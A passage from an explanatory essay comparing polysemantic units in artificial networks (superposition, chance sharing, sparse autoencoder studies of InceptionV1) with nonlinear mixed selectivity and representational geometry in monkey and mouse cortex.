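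Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained networks on the task without the mixing. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it used five to seven units for each feature, and each unit served 10 to 12 features. So sparse features and a shortage of units are not always enough to make units polysemantic; the training objective matters too. InceptionV1 learned to classify photographs, and neither version of this task reproduces that objective.

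### Features that don't line up with units

Polysemantic units can also result from a rotation of the features, as in the two-unit example in the first section. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) presents this as the basic reason for polysemanticity. Its examples are units that Dreyer and colleagues found near the output of ResNet50, another image classifier. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. The paper argues that we shouldn't expect the units' axes to have a special meaning, because choosing new axes doesn't move the points in activation space. It acknowledges that activation functions encourage features to line up with units to some extent.

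Researchers can test whether the units' axes have a special role by rotating a layer's activations at random. The rotation preserves the information, because the next layer's weights could undo it. If the units' axes have no special role, the new axes should respond to recognisable things as often as the units did. Of the two such comparisons in the previous section, only the later one, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, favoured single units.

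Judging each direction only by its strongest inputs makes the test too easy to pass. Shi and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the strongest inputs for random directions looked coherent about as often as those for trained units. The later result therefore seems more informative, and it counts against the idea that image features lie at arbitrary angles to the units. Many individual features could still fail to align with any single unit.

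Another difficulty for pure rotation is that two features can't produce activation patterns at right angles if both activate a unit like 4e:55. Consider the pattern that a cat face alone produces across the layer and the pattern that a car front alone produces. They are at right angles only if the products of their activations, taken unit by unit, add up to zero. No activation is negative after the ReLU, so none of the products is negative, and the product for 4e:55 is positive because both features activate it. The sum is therefore greater than zero.

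Overlap between two features doesn't prove that the layer has more features than units. If a cat produces the activations (1, 1) in two units and a car produces (1, 0), the patterns overlap and the first unit is polysemantic. Yet the second unit gives exactly the amount of cat, and the first minus the second gives exactly the amount of car, even when both are present. Establishing superposition requires counting the features that a single decoder can recover and comparing that count with the number of dimensions in the layer. Shi and colleagues call the ratio of features to dimensions the packing degree. It is 1.5 for the six features in four units, provided the features are rare enough, and 2 for a pair with opposite signs.

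### Sharing by chance

A network can also have polysemantic units even when it has enough room to represent every feature separately. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. A network's weights are random before training, so two features may happen to activate the same unit more strongly than any other unit. Training then strengthens these initial preferences, and both features can stay on that unit. They demonstrate this with theory and with experiments on small networks, and identify two conditions that can produce it, regularisation (a penalty that here favours few or small activations) and noise in the units.

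Such collisions can be common even when units far outnumber features, for the same reason that shared birthdays are common in small groups. If each of n features is assigned at random to one of m units, the expected number of pairs that share a unit is n(n − 1)/(2m). With 100 features and 1,000 units, about five pairs would share a unit, even though about nine tenths of the units would have no feature assigned to them.

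In a simple version of the experiment, no two features are ever present together. Two features can then share a unit without causing errors, so training does little to separate them. Features that often occurred together would interfere with each other, and training should then separate them. This kind of sharing therefore probably depends on which features occur together in the training data. Cats and cars could plausibly share a unit this way, since few photographs show both.

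Superposition and chance make different predictions about wider networks. If features share units because there are too few units, adding more should reduce the sharing, and a network with plenty of units should perform best without any. If the sharing arises by chance, some of it should remain in wide networks even though it brings no benefit.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found signs that both starting conditions and a shortage of units can lead to polysemantic units, in networks trained to decode 512 features. Some networks started with biases that averaged zero and others with negative biases, which led to more monosemantic units. With more than 512 units, the more monosemantic networks performed better. The others had kept polysemantic units although a better solution was available, as one would expect if starting conditions matter. With too few units, the more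 polysemantic networks performed better, as one would expect if sharing units helps with a shortage. Many units became monosemantic even in networks where the units did not outnumber the features.

There is also some evidence that a shortage of units affects networks outside toy models. Kong and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, split units into several with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On tasks made of logical rules, this lowered measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially where units had carried many features. The same change improved convolutional networks. But extra units might help an image network for other reasons, so better accuracy alone doesn't show that the network had too few units for its features.

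### The car circuit in InceptionV1

The best-known evidence from a real vision network is the InceptionV1 circuit described in the first section, which spreads a clean car feature over dog units in the next layer.

InceptionV1 separates cars from dogs in one layer, then combines the clean car signal with unrelated ones in the next. The mixing therefore can't result from a failure to distinguish cars from dogs. We would expect this mixing if the next layer had too few units to give cars one of their own. The rest of the network must also be able to recover some of the car information, because InceptionV1 goes on to classify vehicles.

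The circuit fits incidental polysemanticity less well, at least in its simplest form, where chance places two whole features on the same unit. The car feature is spread over several units, as in the code for six features. But a feature could also be spread out because it doesn't line up with the axes, and the circuit doesn't show whether the layer represents more features than it has units. The circuit is also a single example, which Olah and colleagues chose because it was clear.

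### How a sparse autoencoder works

To look for superposition more systematically, researchers need a way to estimate a layer's features without knowing them in advance. The sparse autoencoders mentioned in the previous section try to do this. An autoencoder takes the activations x of a layer and computes a longer list z:

z = ReLU(Vx + c)

It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ:

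x′ = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts the directions, together with the weights V and the biases c, to reduce

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The autoencoder's training loss has two parts. The first is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second, called the L1 penalty, discourages the autoencoder from using many directions at once, and λ sets its strength. Researchers usually allow several times as many directions as the layer has units. Training the autoencoder doesn't change the image network.

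The six-feature code illustrates why this might recover features. When feature {1,2} is present, the activations are (1, 1, 0, 0). An autoencoder with directions of length 1 could rebuild them from the separate axes of units 1 and 2, each with a weight of 1, for a total of 2. Or it could learn the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and use it alone with a weight of 1.41. The second option has the lower penalty, and its direction matches the feature. With enough examples of each feature on its own, an autoencoder should find all six pairs.

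The sparsity penalty can't resolve inputs that are inherently ambiguous, such as one that activates all four units equally. It can also favour a single direction for two features that often occur together, so a learned direction is only an estimate of a feature.

### The missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to five early layers of the network. She took activations from ten positions in each training photograph, favouring positions with strong activity, and trained the autoencoders on five billion samples. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many directions as there were units, depending on the layer. She checked what a direction responded to by looking at photographs from ten levels of activation, instead of concentrating on the strongest, as is usual.

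Earlier researchers had found units in one of these layers that detect curves at many orientations, but none for certain angles. Gorton tested the learned directions on artificial curves with various orientations and radii. Some directions closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to the missing orientations. The layer therefore contained information about those curves, although no single unit represented it.

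The autoencoders also split up units that respond to several things. One earlier-layer unit that previous researchers couldn't classify contributed to directions for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex striped patterns. Another, which detects boundaries and prefers those with fur on one side, separated into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur.

Gorton's most detailed example is a "double curve" unit, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two directions for single curves and a third that still responded to both. She suspected the third was a flaw in the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve direction fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve directions rose.

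These results show that units are not always the best elements for describing the network, but they are weaker evidence for superposition. An autoencoder with eight times as many directions as units can find more directions than there are units, whatever the layer contains, so the number it finds proves little. The missing curves are stronger evidence because Gorton checked them with images that weren't used to train the autoencoder. But orientation varies continuously, and an autoencoder could divide the same range of curves into more or fewer pieces depending on its size. The extra curve detectors might therefore be finer divisions of one feature instead of separate features that have to share units. The double-curve unit doesn't have this problem, since its two orientations are far apart.

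Gorton describes her results as examples and does not claim to have tested the pattern systematically. The results come from layers that detect curves, textures and boundaries, well before the layers that detect cats and cars. An appendix covers the layer that contains 4e:55, but it only examines how that layer's features are distributed over its branches, which are groups of channels that process patches of different sizes.

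Gorton first trained autoencoders on single branches in two of the five layers, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. When she trained an autoencoder on all the branches of a layer together, many features seemed to be spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the branch with the largest patches had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of features that are spread across layers. If such features are common, comparing the number of features with the number of units in one layer gives a wrong estimate of the network's capacity.

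### Counting features in trained networks

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turned the output of a sparse autoencoder into a measure of superposition. They calculate each direction's share pᵢ of all the activation in the autoencoder, and from these shares an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F, the effective number of features, is 100 if 100 directions are equally active and much lower if a few of them dominate. Dividing F by the number of units gives the effective number of features per unit, and a value above 1 indicates superposition. In toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the weights.

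In theory, superposition should fail when most features are active on every input. Results from Bereska and colleagues agreed with this. They compressed networks that reverse or sort short sequences, which are tasks that meet this condition, and the networks never exceeded one effective feature per unit. With further compression, the networks lost features and eventually stopped working.

The measure can also separate superposition from polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) discusses noise during training as another possible cause of polysemantic units. Dropout, for example, switches off units at random, so a network may copy each feature onto several units as a safeguard, and each unit then has to take part in more features. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half. They suggest that the copies leave room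 for fewer features, in which case units can become more polysemantic while superposition decreases.

Bereska and colleagues measured how the number of features changed when they trained vision networks on images altered to cause mistakes. In ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, wider versions gained more features from this training. In single-layer networks, narrow versions lost features and wide ones gained them. We would expect this dependence on width if space limits the number of features. The counts can't be used to determine how many features an ordinary image network has, because they also depend on the size and settings of the autoencoder used to count them. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way.

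This is one reason nobody has measured the share of each cause in a trained model. Such a measurement would need a reliable list of the model's features and their directions, and evidence of which features would separate if the layer had more room. Toy models make superposition a good explanation for the car circuit and for some of the units Gorton split. It is plausible for 4e:55, but cats and cars could also have ended up on the same unit by chance and stayed there because they seldom appear together.

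## What does mixed selectivity do in prefrontal cortex?

The leading theory is that nonlinear mixed selectivity makes combinations of variables easy for other neurons to use. A monkey may have to look left at a picture under one rule and right at the same picture under another, so neither the picture nor the rule alone determines the response. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, argue that purely selective neurons could carry all the information such a task requires, but the neurons that act on that information could make little use of it. They compare this with the retina, which contains all the information an animal needs to recognise an object, but in a form that only a complicated circuit can use.

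They also give a simpler reason to expect mixing of some kind. When a monkey learns a demanding task, about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons take part in it. If each neuron could serve only one task, the monkey would run out of prefrontal neurons after two or three tasks. This suggests that tasks share neurons, but not that the mixing has to be nonlinear.

### Exactly one of two

The argument for nonlinear mixing assumes a simple readout neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and responds if the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose a is 1 for a loud sound and 0 for a quiet one, and b is 1 for a bright light and 0 for a dim one. The animal should respond if exactly one of the two is 1. This is called the exclusive-or problem.

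| a | b | a + b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear readout that receives only a and b can't compute their exclusive-or. Suppose it multiplies a by u and b by v, and responds when the sum is greater than a threshold θ. It must respond to a alone and to b alone, so u and v must both be greater than θ. It must stay silent when a and b are both 0, so θ can't be negative. But then u + v is also greater than θ, so the readout responds when a and b are both 1, which it shouldn't.

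Adding a neuron that computes ab lets the readout calculate a + b − 2ab, which is 1 in the two middle rows and 0 in the others, so any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the correct responses. Adding a linear mixed neuron with the response a + b doesn't help, because any weighted sum of a, b and a + b is still a weighted sum of a and b.

In the activation space of the first two neurons, the four conditions are the corners of a square. The two that require a response are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two. Adding a third axis for a + b tilts the square but leaves it flat, so the two pairs still can't be separated. If the third axis is ab instead, the corner where both variables are 1 moves out of the plane of the other three, and a flat surface can separate the pairs.

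The neuron doesn't have to compute exactly ab. For two binary variables, any neuron's response is a constant plus multiples of a, b and ab. If the coefficient of ab isn't zero, the neuron is a nonlinear mixed neuron, and a readout can use it to solve the problem. The model neuron from the first section that fired at 1 − S·C would work equally well.

There are 16 ways to divide four conditions into those that require a response and those that don't. A readout of a and b can produce all of them except exclusive-or and its opposite, and adding the nonlinear neuron lets it produce those two as well. The difference is much larger in more complicated tasks. Fusi and colleagues explain that the number of divisions a simple readout can produce grows exponentially with the dimensionality of its inputs.

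The maximum dimensionality depends on the type of selectivity. A task with n variables of k values each has kⁿ conditions, and the responses of nonlinear mixed neurons can occupy up to kⁿ dimensions. Those of purely selective and linear mixed neurons can occupy at most n(k − 1) + 1, because each variable contributes k − 1 dimensions. Both counts include one dimension for the distance of the points from the origin. For three variables with four values each, the maximum is 64 dimensions with nonlinear mixing and 10 without it.

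The neurons must also differ from one another to reach the higher number of dimensions. A hundred copies of the neuron that computes ab would add only one dimension. Fusi and colleagues therefore consider diversity as important as nonlinearity, which would make the variety of prefrontal responses useful in itself.

### The sequence-memory experiment

The main evidence in their review comes from Rigotti and colleagues (2013), who reanalysed recordings from 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. These include the neuron from the first section that preferred one object in recognition blocks.

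Each trial began when the monkey grasped a bar and looked at the centre of a screen. It saw one of four objects, waited, saw one of the other three and waited again. In recognition blocks, the monkey then saw a second sequence. It had to release the bar if this sequence matched the first, and otherwise hold on until a matching one appeared. In recall blocks, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it had seen earlier, in their original order. The task changed every 100 to 150 trials. Four first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks make 24 conditions.

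Many neurons had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One responded mainly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C. Averaging this neuron's responses over all the object pairs would hide most of what it signals.

Rigotti and colleagues tested how much information such averages leave out by removing each neuron's ordinary selectivity for one variable and then trying to decode that variable from the population. To remove selectivity for the task, they added noise to each neuron's responses until its average firing rate was the same in recognition and recall, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. No neuron was then selective for the task by the usual test.

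The population could still carry information about the task. For example, a neuron might fire for object A in recall and for object B in recognition, with the same average rate in both tasks. But if another neuron shows that the object was A, the first neuron's activity reveals the task.

Before the manipulation, decoders identified each of the three variables with a peak accuracy close to 100%. Afterwards, accuracy for the task was at chance early in the trial, then rose towards its original level as the monkey saw more objects. Accuracy was higher when the decoder used more neurons. The results were similar for the first and second objects.

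A calculation helps explain the rise during the trial. Every neuron's average is now the same in both tasks, and so is the average of any weighted sum of the neurons. A single threshold on that sum therefore can't separate all the recall conditions from all the recognition conditions. At best, it classifies all but one correctly. Before any object appears there are only two conditions, so the best possible result is one out of two, which is chance. It rises to seven out of eight after the first object and 23 out of 24 after the second.

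Rigotti and colleagues recorded the 237 neurons over multiple sessions and combined the responses as though they had recorded all the neurons at once. This ignores fluctuations that neurons share on a single trial, but their checks suggested that it made little difference to the decoding.

### Counting what a readout can do

Rigotti and colleagues then estimated the dimensionality of the activity. Measuring it directly is difficult because noise scatters the points in every direction, so that even a flat arrangement appears to fill the space. Instead, they used the link between dimensionality and the number of divisions a readout can learn. For 24 conditions there are 2²⁴ possible divisions, or about 16.8 million. They estimated how many of these a linear readout could learn well enough to classify trials it hadn't been trained on. A division that depends on accidental noise fails this test.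 If N is the number of successful divisions, the dimensionality is

d = log₂ N

N depends on how many neurons the readout receives, so Rigotti and colleagues also wanted to test larger populations than they had recorded. They made extra neurons by relabelling the objects. For example, a recorded neuron's responses to objects A, B, C and D could serve as a new neuron's responses to B, D, A and C. Relabelling can't make an additive neuron nonlinear, but relabelled copies of a few unusual neurons could add dimensions that the real population lacks. They checked for this and report that their procedure added no artificial dimensions.

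For comparison, they simulated neurons that were as noisy as the real ones but each selective for a single variable. In the delay after the second object, the dimensionality of the recorded activity reached the maximum of 24 as they included more neurons, while that of the simulated activity stayed below 8. This agrees with the counting argument, which says that purely selective neurons can produce at most 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8 dimensions here. Because of the 16 extra dimensions, a readout of the real activity could learn at least 65,000 times as many divisions.

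Twenty-four specialised neurons, each responding to only one condition, could reach the same maximum. But most of the recorded neurons responded to many conditions, and the most selective ones contributed little to the dimensionality. Highly specialised responses do seem important elsewhere. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) examined a navigation task in which the location of the reward was the exclusive-or of a remembered cue and a visible one. Some neurons towards the back of the cortex responded to a single type of trial, and relatively few of them were enough to represent the reward's location accurately. Activity in these areas was necessary for accurate performance, but interrupting it would affect everything they do, not only the mixing.

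Rigotti and colleagues trained a simulated neuron to perform a new task from recorded prefrontal activity. This showed that a neuron could learn from such high-dimensional activity, but not that neurons in the brain do. To connect dimensionality with behaviour, they compared correct trials with mistakes.

### When the monkeys made mistakes

The monkeys made too few mistakes in the recognition task, so the comparison covers only the 12 conditions of the recall task. It uses 121 neurons with enough error trials. The dimensionality was close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Differences in the number of trials, the average firing rate or the variability of single neurons did not explain the drop.

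A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately on error trials, which suggests that the monkeys' mistakes were not caused by forgetting an object. However, the nonlinear part of the neurons' responses was weaker on error trials. The difference between correct and error trials remained after Rigotti and colleagues subtracted the linear part of the responses, but became negligible when they subtracted the nonlinear part instead.

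So the information about the objects was still present, but less available in combination with the rest of the task. We would expect this if later neurons depend on nonlinear mixing, although something else could have caused both the mistakes and the weaker mixing. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that neurons also mix in signals from outside the task, which vary from trial to trial. By their calculations, these signals disturb strongly nonlinear neurons more than purely selective ones.

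Fusi and colleagues mention that the dimensionality of frontal activity also drops on error trials in rodents. They cite another study in which a moderate dose of amphetamine improved the separation of the high-dimensional parts of prefrontal activity, while larger doses worsened it. Giving a drug can reveal more about causes than comparing trials, but amphetamine changes much else in the brain.

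### A weaker effect in a spatial task

Dang and colleagues did not find the same link with errors. Their monkeys saw a white square, remembered its location for three seconds and then saw a second square. The monkey had to keep looking at the centre of the screen if the location was the same, and look at the second square if it was different. The monkey thus had to remember a stimulus if it came first, but compare the same stimulus with memory if it came second.

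Dang and colleagues counted a neuron as nonlinear mixed if its location preference depended on whether the square came first or second. This was true of 35 of 404 neurons (8.7%) in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 29 of 654 (4.4%) in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that is also active in working-memory tasks. A difference remained after they corrected for the prefrontal sample's greater overall selectivity. Comparing the first square with the delay gave similar results, with 11.5% in prefrontal cortex and 5.7% in parietal cortex.

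These percentages are low partly because the test examines only one combination of variables. They are also close to chance, since at the test's 5% significance level about one neuron in twenty should pass even if none has nonlinear selectivity. The parietal figure of 4.4% is therefore no evidence of nonlinear mixing, and the true prefrontal figure may be well below 8.7%. This study alone cannot show how common mixed neurons are across the cortex.

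The link with behaviour is mixed. Within each session, the second square appeared at one reference location whenever the two locations differed, and the monkeys gradually learned that location. Their overall performance improved, although they became worse at recognising a match at the reference location. Over the same period, the F-ratio of the interaction, which measures nonlinear mixing and should be about 1 when there is none, rose from 0.99 to 1.15 in prefrontal neurons and from 0.96 to 1.02 in parietal neurons. Most of the prefrontal increase came from neurons that became more selective for the location of the second square, which the monkeys could now use to guide their choice.

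The statistic was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials in prefrontal cortex, and it didn't change significantly in parietal cortex either. If nonlinear mixing were necessary for correct choices, the statistic should have fallen on error trials. But Dang and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear mixing was already so weak that they might not have detected a further decrease.

The two studies also measured different things. Rigotti and colleagues counted the divisions a readout could learn from a whole population, which could reveal small nonlinear effects spread over many neurons. Dang and colleagues tested neurons one at a time. Their spatial task, remembering a location and comparing it with another, also requires fewer combinations than remembering two objects and their order for two kinds of test. The absence of an effect in the spatial task makes it unlikely that every prefrontal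 error involves a failure of nonlinear mixing, but it doesn't refute the earlier result.

### Discrimination and generalisation

High dimensionality also has a drawback, because a readout with many dimensions available can learn to treat any two conditions differently, even when it should treat them alike. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) studied this problem in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*. Discrimination means responding differently to similar inputs, while generalisation means responding the same way to different versions of one input.

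Sparseness here means how few inputs a mixed neuron responds to. If neurons have high thresholds, each responds to only a few combinations. A small change in the input then activates a largely different set of neurons, which helps discrimination and harms generalisation. With lower thresholds, similar inputs activate many of the same neurons.

The fly's system for learning odours has about 2,000 neurons of the relevant type. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (2024) uses this system to illustrate the extreme case in which only one neuron responds to each odour. The fly could then represent no more than 2,000 odours and would miss an odour whenever its neuron failed to respond. It also couldn't apply what it had learned about one odour to a similar mixture. The review suggests that sparse but not extremely sparse responses are a compromise.

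Another kind of generalisation involves new combinations of familiar variables. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (2024) gives the example of red and blue circles and triangles. The experimenter trains a readout to tell red circles from red triangles, then tests it on the blue shapes. Researchers call its accuracy on the blue shapes cross-condition generalisation performance. If this accuracy is high, they call the population's representation of shape abstract, meaning that the same readout works whatever the colour.

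Let a be the shape (0 for circle, 1 for triangle) and b the colour (0 for red, 1 for blue). The table compares three possible codes.

| Neurons | Can a readout solve exclusive-or? | Can it learn shape on one colour and apply it to the other? |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | no | yes |
| a, b and 0.5ab | yes | yes |
| one neuron for each combination | yes | no |

In the last row, training on blue shapes gives the readout no information about the two neurons that respond to red shapes. The middle row has both advantages. A blue circle produces the activations (0, 1, 0) and a blue triangle (1, 1, 0.5). A readout trained on these two could use their difference, (1, 0, 0.5), as its weights. The weighted sum is then 0 for the blue circle and 1.25 for the blue triangle, so a sensible threshold is the midpoint, 0.625. A red triangle produces (1, 0, 0) and a sum of 1, which is above the threshold, and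 a red circle produces a sum of 0. The readout therefore classifies both red shapes correctly, although it was trained only on blue ones.

This works only because the nonlinear neuron is fairly weak. If it responded with ab instead of 0.5ab, the red triangle would fall on the new threshold, and with an even stronger response the readout would misclassify it. But a weaker response makes exclusive-or harder, because the readout must give the neuron a larger weight, which amplifies its noise. A population can therefore have high dimensionality and generalise well if the nonlinear part is strong enough to use but not so strong that it distorts the underlying square too much.

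Linear mixed neurons can preserve that square. If each neuron responds to its own weighted sum of shape and colour, the population can be a rotated version of one with separate shape and colour neurons, and a linear readout generalises equally well from either. Linear mixing therefore allows generalisation, though it adds no dimensions. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* (2025) proposes that such neurons help the population's code for gaze content and social state generalise across conditions.

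### Activity that is both separable and abstract

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) tested whether real neurons achieve this combination. Two monkeys learned whether to release a button or keep holding it for each of four images. Depending on the image, a correct response either earned a reward or only avoided a penalty. The rules for all four images differed between two contexts, which made eight conditions. The context changed without a signal after 50 to 70 trials.

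The monkeys' accuracy fell below chance on the first image after the rules changed. Once they had experienced the new rules with one or more images, they performed above chance on images they hadn't yet seen in the new context. They must have inferred that the rules had changed for all the images at once, so the context was a useful variable even though nothing on the screen showed it.

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in two frontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. The task's eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, three of which correspond to context, reward and action. The researchers trained a linear decoder on each division and averaged its accuracy over all 35. This average is called shattering dimensionality, and its chance level is 0.5. It differs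 from the logarithm that Rigotti and colleagues used, but both rise with the number of divisions a readout can learn.

Around the time an image appeared, before the neurons could respond to it, average decoding accuracy was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.74 in anterior cingulate cortex. All three areas represented context and the previous trial's reward in an abstract format. Only the two frontal areas represented the previous action this way, although a decoder could also identify it from the hippocampus. To test whether the neurons simply used a separate direction for each of the three variables, Bernardi and colleagues simulated such a code with the same generalisation performance. Its average decoding accuracy was significantly lower than that of the recorded neurons.

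The format of the representation changed during the trial. After the image appeared, average decoding accuracy rose to about 0.88 in all three areas. A decoder could still identify the context from dorsolateral prefrontal activity about 90% of the time, but one trained under some conditions no longer generalised to others. The same neurons can therefore represent a variable abstractly at one moment and not the next, perhaps because they are combining it with the image to choose an action.

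On error trials, cross-condition generalisation for context was lower by 0.11 in the hippocampus and by 0.07 in each frontal area. Ordinary decoding of context didn't fall significantly. This resembles the earlier finding that mistakes affect the form of the information more than its presence, but the evidence that the two measures differ is weak. In the frontal areas, ordinary decoding fell by 0.05 to 0.06, nearly as much as generalisation, and the decrease wasn't significant only because these estimates were more uncertain.

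Bernardi and colleagues found a similar combination in an artificial network trained to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were larger than 4. Training put only those two variables in an abstract format in the network's last hidden layer, but a linear decoder could still learn nearly all of the 35 divisions from that layer, with an average accuracy of 0.96.

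### How learning changes the mixture

Most of these recordings came from animals that already knew their task. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, instead started recording on the day two monkeys first encountered an exclusive-or rule. A blue or green stimulus appeared, followed by a square or a diamond. Only blue with square and green with diamond led to a reward. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, but they learned to look away early when no reward was coming.

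Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 prefrontal neurons, with a new sample in each session. Neurons from the earliest sessions mixed colour, shape and their combination in what looked like random proportions, and decoders could identify all three, as the high-dimensional account predicts. Over several weeks, colour and shape became harder to decode, as did the width of the shapes, which was never relevant to the task. The combination that predicted the reward stayed as easy to decode as before. Average decoding accuracy over all 35 possible divisions of the conditions fell, so learning had lowered the dimensionality.

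It had not removed nonlinear mixing. A neuron that responds only to the rewarded combinations is still nonlinearly mixed with respect to colour and shape, though it is purely selective if we define its variable as "reward expected". But when most neurons mix colour and shape in the same way, they add few dimensions. A population can therefore have nonlinear mixing without high dimensionality. In this experiment, the neurons lost the diversity that Fusi and colleagues emphasise.

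Since the combination also predicted the reward, the neurons might have been signalling that a reward was coming. To address this, Wójcik and colleagues introduced pink and khaki, which followed the same two rules as blue and green. They analysed activity before the shape appeared, when the monkey knew which rule applied but not whether it would get a reward. Early in learning, neurons that distinguished the two rules for the old colours didn't do so consistently for the new ones. By the end, the recorded neurons' rule preferences for the two colour pairs were positively correlated (r = 0.37), and a decoder trained on one pair generalised better to the other than it had at the start.

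The drop in dimensionality seems to conflict with the maximal dimensionality that Rigotti and colleagues found in trained monkeys. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain the conflict. Their animals practised a single complete task from the first day, whereas animals in other studies often learn a task in parts or switch between blocks with different demands. A monkey that alternates between recognition and recall has to keep many combinations available, but one that has learned a single fixed rule can ignore everything except the outcome. Fusi and colleagues had already made an exception for tasks that depend on one variable, where they consider it best to encode only that variable. An exclusive-or task may become one of these once an animal has mastered the rule.

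## How common are mixed-selective neurons across the cortex?

In mice, mixed selectivity seems to be normal in most cortical regions tested so far. The partial exceptions are some of the primary sensory areas, the first cortical areas to receive signals from the eyes, ears and skin. This evidence is indirect, because the largest study tested whether the neurons in each region fall into distinct types and did not count mixed-selective neurons.

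Neurons with mixed selectivity can still belong to a type. In recordings by Wójcik and colleagues, many prefrontal neurons responded to both colour and shape by the end of training, but they combined the two in much the same way.

### Distinct types or a continuous mixture

Researchers look for types of neuron by comparing the neurons' weights on the task variables, which usually come from a regression. Each neuron's weights are its coordinates in a space with one axis per variable. If the neurons form separate clusters in this space, physiologists call the population categorical. If they form a single continuous cloud, physiologists call it non-categorical or category-free. The table shows three invented populations of four neurons, with each neuron's weights on the stimulus and the animal's choice.

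| Weights (stimulus, choice) | Mixed neurons? | Clusters? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | no | yes |
| (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, −1) | yes | yes |
| (1, 0.2), (0.6, 0.8), (−0.3, 1), (0.9, −0.5) | yes | no |

Every neuron in the second row responds to both variables, but the four neurons form two clusters. Such clustering is the basis for the distinction between categorical and category-free mixed selectivity in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022). A linear readout can recover the stimulus and the choice from any of these populations. The difference matters more to a researcher examining one neuron at a time, who could easily label the neurons in the first row but not those in the third.

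Studies of rats have found evidence both for and against distinct categories of neurons. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) found a category-free population in the posterior parietal cortex. Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) found categories in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region above the eyes, and concluded that types of neurons there encode single decision variables. Both results could be right, since they come from different regions.

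Researchers also disagree about which arrangement would suit a brain better. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites theoretical work in which separate groups of neurons need less energy and fewer connections, at least under some assumptions. Churchland instead argued, in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, that a less structured brain is easier to organise because its axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, don't need precise targets.

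Liam Paninski, one of Posani's co-authors, suggested to The Transmitter that specialised neurons might seem more common than they are because of how they are recorded. Studies that report them typically use a single electrode, which can miss quieter neighbouring cells that respond to a range of stimuli. Newer probes record many cells at once and are less likely to miss them.

### One task across the mouse cortex

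Posani and colleagues tried to settle the matter by applying one test to many regions in animals performing the same task. They used public recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that trains mice on a standard task. A visual stimulus appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earns water by turning a wheel to bring it to the centre. The stimulus varies in contrast from trial to trial. It appears on the left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials and on the right 80% of the time in others, so the mouse can also use what it has learned about the current block.

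The first version of the preprint covers 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions, recorded in 153 sessions. Posani and colleagues report more than 14,000 neurons in the abstract of a revised version. *Nature* published the study in July 2026 with "highly separable" in the title instead of "always high-dimensional". The figures below come from the first version.

For each neuron, Posani and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts its activity during one second around the appearance of the stimulus. The model uses eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the stimulus, the mouse's choice, the outcome, wheel movement, whisker movement, and licking. Each variable's influence can change over that second, so they summed its effect over time to get one weight. On average, the model explained 16% of the variation in a neuron's activity. They excluded neurons whose activity the model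 predicted too poorly, then regions with fewer than 50 remaining neurons, which left about 20 of the 43 regions for the clustering test.

A program called k-means then sorted each region's neurons into clusters by their eight weights. K-means always produces clusters, even from a shapeless cloud, so Posani and colleagues needed a measure of their quality. They used the silhouette score, which for each neuron is

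s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

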